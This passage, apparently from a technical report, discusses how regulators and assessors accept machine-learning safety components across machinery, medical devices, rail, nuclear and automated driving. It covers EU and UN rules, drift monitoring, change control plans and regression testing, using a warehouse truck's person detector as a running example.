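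The engineer reviewing the truck's hazard analysis has a harder task than the radiologist in one respect. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion can still check it against the X-ray, but if a hazard analysis has 180 well-written entries and should have 200, nothing in it shows the engineer that 20 are missing.

TR 5469 also warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk sufficiently and can add new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who doesn't know about the ice, takes over. The document mentions giving the supervisor a separate simulation that shows the likely outcome of each decision. That would help this driver if the simulation included the ice.

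Review is still useful. In the Toronto trial, doctors rejected many learned plans, probably helped by seeing two plans side by side without knowing which came from the machine. A maker can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. Suppose engineers delete 20 known events from old hazard analyses and ask colleagues to review them as usual. If the colleagues notice that 8 are missing, the catch rate is 40 percent, with a confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent. This rate is a better basis for the tool's confidence level than the reviewer's job title, and measuring it follows the FDA's advice to test the reviewer and model together instead of the model alone.

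### When an independent calculation can replace trust

Engineers reply that they need not trust the reviewer if a second program can check the answer. Radiotherapy departments already check plans made with ordinary planning software this way. A separate program recalculates the dose from the finished plan, and physicists may also measure the beams before treatment. These checks work equally well whether a person or a neural network wrote the plan, and their results don't depend on how tired a reviewer is or how impressive the plan looks.

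The reply is convincing wherever the right answer can be calculated. A full simulation can confirm the stopping distance of the chosen brakes, and a test that someone else wrote can expose the faulty restart timer. In the SAFARI cases, conventional code can look up the integrity level from the three ratings, so that step doesn't need a language model. Each checking program is itself a tool, classed as T2 under IEC 61508, but engineers know how to qualify a program that performs a defined calculation.

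A check is less convincing when it starts from the same mistaken input as the tool. If a learned program has drawn the outline of the tumour a centimetre too low, the second dose calculation will still confirm the dose, even though the plan delivers it to the wrong place. Similarly, looking up the integrity level from a wrong controllability rating will give a wrong level. Completeness is harder still to check, because a program can confirm that every listed hazard has a requirement and a test, but no calculation can produce the full list of hazards in a warehouse.

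The maker can limit the effect of the model's errors on the hazard analysis, although it cannot replace the engineers' own list with an automatic check. The engineers finish their list first. The model then proposes additions, which the engineers accept or reject with a written reason. The model may not delete an event or lower a rating, so anything it misses leaves the engineers' list unchanged. The most common remaining error is a surplus event that takes up an hour of somebody's time.

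## Whether one generic standard can serve every sector

A firm that sells one person detector to makers of warehouse trucks, hospital carts and locomotives may have to prove the same network safe three times, to assessors who use different documents. Supporters of a generic standard consider much of this work wasted. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, expects uniform requirements for driverless vehicles to prevent "fragmented approaches" that have confused developers and made extra work for them (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). Suppliers who sell to several industries have even more to gain from shared requirements.

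A generic standard also helps industries that have no rules of their own for learned components. The robot standard ISO 10218 shows how such gaps arise. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared its 2011 and 2025 editions. The first part of the new edition excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, nuclear sites and applications on mobile platforms. Makers of excluded systems have to look for another standard, which may not exist.

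Defenders of sector rules reply that safety depends on who is exposed, how badly they could be hurt and what the equipment can safely do when something goes wrong. A device that cuts the power when someone comes near protects a worker beside a conveyor, but could endanger the whole site if fitted to a reactor's cooling pump. The European Union's general law on machine safety exempts machinery designed for nuclear installations if complying with the law could undermine nuclear safety.

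Machinery standards already combine generic and sector-specific approaches. Type A standards cover general principles, type B standards cover subjects such as control systems, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. A type C standard takes precedence if it conflicts with the other two types. So the dispute is mostly about how much each level should contain.

### Machinery and robots

Many machine builders grade their control systems by ISO 13849, a type B standard. Engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a to e. The truck could injure someone severely and works near people all day, but it moves at 1.5 metres per second, so a warehouse worker can usually step aside. That gives level d, which permits between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per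 hour, the same band as SIL 2. As in IEC 61508, the rate applies to hardware, and software has to come from a controlled development process.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 robot standard defines functional safety in more detail than before and aligns it with the current ISO 13849-1 and with IEC 62061, the machinery standard derived from IEC 61508. It also uses a term about network messages from IEC 61508. A robot maker therefore follows sector rules for the robot and mostly generic rules for its controls.

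None of this gives an assessor a way to judge a trained network. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, advises using conventional technology wherever it can do the task, but says this may change as the technology advances. Its magazine, DGUV Forum, describes AI-based assistance systems as a way to benefit from AI now without a rigorous safety proof. A camera that slows the truck early, while a certified scanner handles the stop, would be one such system.

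The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for such systems when they are built into a machine. The European Union's reason, given in the recitals, is that these systems are dependent on data, opaque, autonomous and connected, which might make harm more likely and more severe.

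A lack of standards is another reason for outside assessment. A product category with a serious inherent risk goes on the strict list if, for instance, no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards, and products that follow them are legally presumed to conform. The European Commission can later move a category to the milder list, which lets makers declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. That list already includes protective devices that detect people, such as the truck's laser scanner.

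*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits the notified bodies' assessment of a machine with a built-in learning system to the learning system itself. An assessor could therefore approve the truck's detector without judging its brakes, although detecting a worker at 2.5 metres is enough only if the truck can stop within that distance. The truck's maker remains responsible for the combination.

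A supplier can also have a detector assessed once and sell it separately. According to the recitals, a machine does not need a new outside assessment solely because it contains a component that has already passed one. Supporters of common rules want this saving, but reusing the assessment also creates a risk that a truck maker will fit a detector approved for 1.5 metres per second to a truck that travels at 3. Only the truck maker's own risk assessment guards against this.

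### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Developers train the truck's network before sale and do not change its parameters afterwards. It is unclear whether such a network counts as self-evolving. The Danish Technological Institute notes in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* that the term has no official definition. The institute's working definition covers software that generalises from data, whether it is trained before or during use. Its example, a safety camera that detects people around robots, is very close to the truck's detector.

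The opposite reading is based on the word "evolving", because a frozen network does not evolve. The recitals also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The institute has a commercial interest in the broad reading, because it sells the examinations that would become compulsory.

The broad reading still seems more convincing. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on data as one that keeps learning. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules during its learning phase if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Few manufacturers could show that a continually learning safety function meets this condition, so under the narrow reading the strict category would contain hardly any products.

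The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that four chapters had been published, but the editors had not fully agreed on AI-supported safety functions and were still working on autonomous mobile machines. The truck's maker needs guidance on both subjects. Because the law is due to apply within weeks, the cautious choice is to book an assessment.

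### Rail and nuclear power

Railways have long avoided relying on sight. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop, so signals keep trains apart. Engineers can specify a signalling rule completely, such as keeping a signal red while the next section is occupied, and the rail software standards developed around such functions. Driverless metros mostly use fences and platform doors to keep people off the track instead of recognising them.

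A driverless train on an open line has to perceive its surroundings in place of a driver. In Germany, the Siemens-led project safe.trAIn began in 2022 and worked on a safety case for learned perception on driverless regional trains. The software standard EN 50716 is a poor fit for such a system because it calls for verifying software against a specification, and person recognition has none. A developer therefore has to persuade the assessor project by project.

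In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which are not binding. The regulators say the care needed depends on how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and they advise developers to build on established safety engineering. This approach is close to the conventional-protection view and to the reasoning behind Sizewell B's second shutdown system.

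The nuclear industry has a practical reason to favour that view. Suppose a reactor's protection system is allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and a real demand occurs once a year. By the 3/*p* rule, operating records would need to cover 3,000 reactor-years without a failure. Engineers can simulate demands, but they will never have as much service experience to draw on as a taxi fleet provides.

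### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different treaties: a UN Regulation, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which each country puts into effect through its own rules.

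The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, so enough objections to block it look unlikely.

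The regulations draw on most of the views about what should earn acceptance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires makers to provide a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the regulation relies on the safety case instead of a single performance figure. The benchmark in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* is a "competent and careful" human driver. This is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, but there are no crash rates for competent and careful drivers.

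Even within one sector, common evidence may not be enough for mutual recognition, because a car tested and approved in one country may meet unfamiliar signs and driving habits in another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's open tasks in May 2026 still included thresholds for system updates and a review of the recognition provisions.

### Why the sectors differ

The following table compares six sectors. Several entries describe drafts, and practice varies between countries.

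| Sector | Governing documents | Who accepts | Main evidence | Safe state | Learned component in the safety function | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800, draft UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority, or the maker in the United States | Safety case, tests, monitoring | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | Allowed | UN thresholds under review |
| Aviation | EASA's proposed rules, draft ED-324 | Aviation authority | Development and learning records | None until the aircraft lands | Up to level C under draft ED-324 | No learning in service |
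| Medical devices | FDA guidance, EU device law | FDA, or a notified body in the EU | Performance study | Often a doctor working without the software | Allowed for the stated use | The FDA can approve planned changes in advance |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, ISO 13849 | Maker, with a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | Risk assessment, technical file | Stopped | Allowed after outside assessment | Some unplanned changes count as a "substantial modification" |
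| Rail | EN 50716 and related standards | Rail authority, with an independent assessor | Safety case, development records | Stopped, but preferably not in a tunnel | No settled route | Assessor reviews safety-related changes |
| Nuclear power | Licence conditions, IEC nuclear standards | Nuclear regulator | Safety case, diverse protection | Shut down and still cooled | No settled route | Regulator reviews significant changes |

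Much of the difference between sectors comes from what each counts as a safe state. A truck can stop within two metres, so a simple device can protect people from a neural network that performs poorly. An aircraft has to keep flying, so the authority needs confidence in the component before take-off. A reactor needs cooling long after shutdown, which is why its designers duplicate protection with different technology.

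Much of the remaining difference between sectors comes from how much data they have. Hospitals hold thousands of X-rays for which doctors can establish the right answer, and driverless taxis cover millions of miles, so regulators in those fields can ask for measured results. Reactors and passenger trains have far fewer comparable events.

Sectors also differ in how much oversight continues after approval. A nuclear regulator supervises a site for its whole life and can review each significant change. A notified body for machinery examines one type of product and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, while thousands of copies go to sites it never visits. The notified body therefore has to put more weight on what the maker can show in advance.

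Other differences between sectors come more from their histories than from the hazards they face. Engineers use SILs, performance levels, automotive integrity levels and aviation assurance levels for largely the same purpose, to grade how strictly to develop a safety function. Each industry also has its own document templates. A common standard could remove much of this duplication without reducing anyone's protection.

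### The AI Act's attempt at common rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to write one set of rules for every sector. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The main requirements would affect the truck as follows.

| Topic | What the Act asks for | What the truck might need |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A process that runs throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | A limit on missed workers before trials begin |
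| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible for the purpose | Images from the kind of warehouse where the truck will work |
| Accuracy and robustness | An appropriate level, with accuracy stated in the instructions, and resilience to faults | A miss rate in the manual and a back-up stop |
| Human oversight | People who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it | An emergency stop and trained staff |

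These requirements resemble those in TR 5469 and have the same main gap, because an assessor cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how many workers the detector may miss. The oversight requirement suits a system that recommends decisions to an official better than one that brakes a truck. If the detector misses someone at 2.5 metres, a supervisor has 0.92 seconds to notice and start braking. The Act lets the oversight measures vary with risk, autonomy and context, so the maker can rely on other protection, but a rule written for the truck would probably have started with that other protection.

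For regulated products, the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and the law on that product requires outside assessment. The uncertainty over "self-evolving" therefore also affects classification under the Act. If the truck's frozen network does not count as self-evolving, its maker could argue that it needs no outside assessment and is not high-risk.

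The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience or performance do not qualify. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. Although the provider states the purpose, a truck maker could therefore exclude its camera by describing it as an efficiency feature only if something else, such as the scanner, protected the workers.

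The same amendments changed how the Act applies to machines. Previously, a truck with a high-risk detector would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. To avoid this overlap, lawmakers chose a "sectoral approach", under which the Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation, through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, lists vision systems that detect humans among the devices affected.

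The result supports both camps. The requirements still come from a law for all sectors and must provide a level of protection consistent with it, but machinery specialists will word them and machinery assessors will apply them. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, although the Commission can exempt them from individual requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

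The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says the rules were delayed so that standards and guidance could be ready first.

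Machine makers did not get the same relief. Outside assessment becomes compulsory in January 2027, more than 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. About 670 machinery standards were under review in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants at the meeting were concerned that these standards covered AI only partially. Until the Machinery Regulation has harmonised standards for AI, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act, once these are available.

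In the meantime, an assessor has to apply general requirements, such as that errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". A strict reading would rule out any detector that ever misses a person. But the regulation allows designers to come as close to its objectives as the state of the art permits, so the notified body has to decide how close a design must come.

### The detector in a hospital and a railway yard

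Suppose the supplier also offers the detector for a cart that carries linen through hospital corridors and for a locomotive that moves wagons around a yard. Carrying linen is not a medical purpose, so the cart is still a machine under the same regulation as the truck, and only its surroundings differ. The locomotive also has a different regulator, because the Machinery Regulation excludes transport on rail networks.

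Slowing the cart to 1 metre per second shortens its stopping distance to 1 metre, but a patient on crutches may still be unable to step aside. Under ISO 13849, rating the hazard as hard to avoid is enough to raise the required performance level from d to e. This cuts the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures for the same detector tenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Stopping is also less safe here, because a cart that halts in a doorway can delay a resuscitation team.

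The locomotive moves at 5 metres per second and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. With the same half-second reaction time, it travels 2.5 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking. The detector must therefore find people at 27.5 metres, 11 times as far away as in the warehouse. With the same camera, a worker who appeared 440 pixels tall at the warehouse distance appears 40 pixels tall at this one.

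| Evidence from the truck | Hospital cart | Locomotive |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data, training and reviews | Transfer | Transfer, perhaps in a new format |
| Check that the onboard network matches the trained one | Transfers if the network and computer are unchanged | Transfers if the network and computer are unchanged |
| Failure rates of camera and computer | Transfer | New estimates for frost and vibration |
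| Hazard analysis | New, with beds and wheelchairs | New, with tracks and moving wagons |
| Measured miss rate | New trials with patients' postures and clothing | New trials outdoors at up to 27.5 metres |
| Brake trials | New | New |
| Notified body's certificate | Valid within its stated conditions | No legal force |

The second row is less helpful than it looks. The training data for a warehouse detector probably included no one in a wheelchair, so the supplier cannot rely on the earlier result and will have to retrain the detector and repeat the check using the same procedure.

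How much work a generic standard can save depends partly on what evidence assessors require. An assessor who gives most weight to a controlled development process can reuse much of the safety file, while one who wants a measured miss rate needs new trials in each setting. The generic standard could sensibly cover terms, data records, software tools and test methods, with each sector setting the permitted failure rate, the safe state and the test conditions. TS 22440 moves toward this division by supplementing the functional safety standards.

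### What would settle the dispute

A supplier could give the same evidence file to a machinery assessor and a rail assessor and record what each accepts. Suppose the file contains 40 items and both assessors accept 22. The rail assessor rejects 12 because the conditions differ and another 6 only because they use the wrong template or grading scale. A common standard could prevent those 6 rejections and spare the supplier a new review of the 22 accepted items, but it would not prevent the other 12 rejections. The case for a generic standard would be strong if such trials regularly found that most rejections were about format, but if most were about conditions such as distance, weather or posture, more of the work should go into sector rules.

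The trial should also count the faults that only the second assessor finds. If the rail assessor notices that every crouching worker in the test images was photographed in the same aisle, the repeated review has protected warehouse workers too. Skipping that review would save the supplier money, but the fault could then go unnoticed until it caused an accident.

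## Whether an acceptance survives changes to the model or its surroundings

An assessor accepts the truck with one trained network and for one set of warehouse conditions. Suppose that six months later the operator replaces the orange vests with dark green uniforms, and then finds from the logs that the accepted network misses some of the people wearing them. The maker has a retrained network that detects these people, but nobody has accepted it.

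Some engineers and regulators hold that an acceptance covers only the tested version, so any retraining means starting again. Others object that slow approval keeps known faults in service. If a fleet's old network fails to detect two workers a week and reassessment takes three months, it will miss about 26 more workers in that time.

### The dispute over radiology software

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In Europe, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, which gradually becomes less accurate as patients and equipment change.

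In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let makers with an existing clearance add capabilities without a new review, provided they monitored the results. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring after release among the FDA's concerns. The FDA also doubted that radiologists would notice a harmful change, since they often need a biopsy to tell whether the software is right about a suspected cancer.

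The FDA and Harrison.ai interpret the same statistic differently. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA had put every submission for one type of software over several years on hold, in each case partly because of deficient performance tests or results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software, so the FDA concluded that past success doesn't show that the next product is sound. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai takes the figure as a sign that the FDA expects too much evidence. The hold rate is consistent with both readings, and it would help to know how many of these products performed worse than their makers had first reported.

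The refusal provides little evidence about retraining an existing product. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would also have admitted entirely new products. For planned updates, the FDA instead recommends a predetermined change control plan.

### Detecting drift in the warehouse

The new uniforms are a case of data drift. Concept drift would occur if the operator decided that trucks must also stop for anyone standing within half a metre of the path. A photograph of a worker just beside the path, which previously required no action, would then require a stop.

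TR 5469 is inconsistent about concept drift: its definition includes a change in the input data, but in its example, a machine's speed increases while the inputs stay the same. This matters because a monitor that watches the images cannot detect that the rule for when to stop has changed.

To detect data drift, the maker could use an alarm based on the detector's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 10 percent of the people detected in the acceptance trials scored below 0.7. Each week, the software takes one image from each of 400 encounters in which the camera detected someone and counts the scores below 0.7.

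- Expected count: 400 × 0.1 = 40
- Standard deviation: √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6
- Alarm: any count above 40 + 3 × 6 = 58

Without drift, the weekly count would exceed 58 and set off the alarm by chance about once in ten years. If the uniforms raise the share of low scores to 16 percent, the expected count is 64, and the alarm has about a three in four chance of going off each week. If the share rises only to 12 percent, the alarm would take about four months on average to go off.

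The alarm has a serious weakness, because people the detector misses completely have no score. If the uniforms hid half of the workers from the detector and left the others' scores unchanged, the share of low scores would stay at 10 percent. The maker therefore also needs to count people whom the laser scanner or ceiling cameras recorded but the detector missed.

To detect concept drift, someone has to label a sample of recent images under the current rules and compare the labels with the network's outputs. A warehouse operator has an easier method. Because people in the warehouse decide when to change its rules, the operator can require a safety review before anyone changes a speed limit or stopping rule.

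In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose different responses to changes in a system and changes in its surroundings. If a robot's behaviour departs from what its certificate covers, its permissions shrink. If the surroundings drift, the old certificate is no longer a valid reference, so the owner has the robot recertified or revises its permitted operating conditions. The distinction is useful, although the preprint comes from a company and offers no field measurements to support it. But workers in green uniforms would still be in the aisles during recertification, so the operator should also slow the trucks until it is finished.

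### Learning in operation

A truck that learned from each day's images might adapt to the uniforms by itself, but TR 5469 allows learning in operation only at usage level D, where the component cannot affect the safety function.

Continued learning moves the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. After a month, a hundred trucks that had each learned from their own aisles would have a hundred different networks, and the test results would not apply to any of them. TR 5469 also warns that learning from common cases can make a model worse at handling rare but real ones. If a truck records 10,000 images of empty aisles for every crouching worker, learning from these images could improve its average accuracy while making it worse at detecting people who crouch.

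The restriction covers level C because indirect influence can also grow. A route planner that learned to take shortcuts through busy aisles might triple how often people depend on the truck stopping. At level D, the segregation holds regardless of what the component learns.

The maker can still collect images from the trucks, retrain the network in its own laboratory and test the result before release. American regulators leave more room for learning in service. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI trained before deployment from AI that keeps learning, and assigns extra monitoring to the second kind. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests setting boundaries for them. These boundaries are most convincing when the software may adjust only one setting, such as image brightness, between two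 limits, because developers can then test the whole range beforehand.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the original device. The current guidance dates from August 2025. The details and examples below come from the December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same version.
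2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker specifies how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a version fails and the cause lies in the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

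One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan for changes allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained model that passes this test can go into use without a new submission. In another version of the example, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

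A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In an example about ventilator settings, the plan describes the change, but the maker judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the change also requires a new submission.

The protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up over time. For example, if each version were allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points.

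For the truck, a similar plan might allow retraining for new clothing if the camera, floor and speed stayed the same. It would not cover raising the top speed to 2 metres per second, because the truck would then need 3 metres to stop instead of 1.88. A plan helps least with unforeseen faults, which are often the ones that most need a quick update.

### How many devices have such a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Other counts suggest that 43 is too low. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found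 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025, which brings the total to 50.

The dates conflict too. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that the first plan in the Dabek study dates from the third quarter of 2023. But FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) describes a heart-imaging program that the agency authorised with a plan in February 2023. Poor records probably explain part of the disagreement, since the radiology review had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its device summaries for 9 of 34 devices. Most AI devices have no plan by any of these counts.

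The same review found no mention in the public summaries of continuous performance monitoring or drift thresholds for retraining. The full plans may contain them, but a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell what would prompt an update.

### Why a small retraining can undo an earlier fix

A toy detector with two parameters shows how retraining for one kind of image can worsen the results for another. It multiplies an object's height by the first parameter and its brightness by the second, adds the products, and brakes if the total is at least 1. Retraining for the dark uniforms changes the first parameter from 0.6 to 0.9 and the second from 0.8 to 0.6.

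| Object | Height | Brightness | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker in a dark uniform | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76, missed | 1.02, detected |
| Crouching worker in a bright vest | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.04, detected | 0.96, missed |
| Shiny carton | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.98, ignored | 0.87, ignored |

The update fixes the new fault but brings back an old one. Parameters of 0.9 and 0.68 would handle all three objects correctly, but nothing steers training toward those values if the new images include no crouching workers.

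Regression testing checks that a new version still does what the old one did correctly. For the truck, it has to cover every condition in the original tests and report a separate result for each. It also has to cover every miss the maker has confirmed since release. Eide and Holt would also make each confirmed failure a mandatory test at recertification. Testers can replay recorded images through the new network overnight, but they have to use the network as converted for the truck's computer.

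Impact analysis identifies effects outside the network. If the new version takes 0.1 seconds longer per decision, the truck travels another 15 centimetres before braking. The drift alarm also needs a new baseline, because the new network may give low scores to 6 percent of people instead of 10. TR 5469 adds that designers have to consider when it is safe to install an update and how to detect one that fails. The maker could update only parked trucks and keep the old version ready in case an update fails.

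None of this renews the old version's record of failure-free hours, most of which no longer counts for the new network.

### An update to a lung-scan program

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under an FDA plan. Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

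The researchers, several of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6 percent of those 83 patients, up from 41.0 percent for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the others, up from 86.6 percent. The plan required version 2 to be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, and it passed.

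The totals don't show some regressions. The published figures imply that the two versions disagreed on ten patients. Version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two whom version 1 had classified correctly, one with the disease and one without. This is a net improvement, but an assessor would want to know what the two patients had in common with others. If a new version of the truck's model corrected eight detections but missed two crouching workers whom the old version had detected, the truck's maker would have to investigate before release.

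The margin was also generous. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 patients, so a ten-point loss would have meant missing about eight of those 34.

### Recalls and repairs after release

Regulators depend on reports from the field to find faults that testing missed. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 of which had 182 recalls in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many faults were present from the start rather than caused by gradual drift, although the newest devices had not been on the market long enough to have late recalls.

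Such figures are also less likely to show drift. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because a decline is not a reportable event.

Between 2022 and late 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo released a software update in November 2024 that made such collisions much less likely, and had installed it on all 1,212 affected cars by the end of December. The formal recall followed in May 2025. If Waymo had waited for the recall before updating the cars, they would have run with the known fault for about five more months. But the recall does not show whether the update made the cars worse at anything else.

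### Comparing frozen and updated networks

Makers could measure both the benefit and the harm of updates on trucks that a scanner already protects. Each truck would run the original network and the latest version on the same images, and neither would control the brakes. Suppose that in a million encounters the original network misses 500 people and the latest version misses 300, including 60 whom the original detects. The updates have then fixed 260 misses and introduced 60.

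The next step would be to check how many of those 60 the maker's regression tests had flagged in advance. If the tests had flagged nearly all of them, a change plan with the same tests could have blocked the faulty versions, and a full reassessment would have added little. If they had flagged only ten, there would be a much stronger case for a new independent assessment after each retraining, provided that the assessors' own tests found more.

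Medical regulators could make a similar comparison by recording the software version in every failure report. The FDA's 2026 order already requires a version history in the labelling for the type of heart-imaging program described above. Comparing devices with and without plans would be less reliable, because makers who apply for plans may also be more careful.
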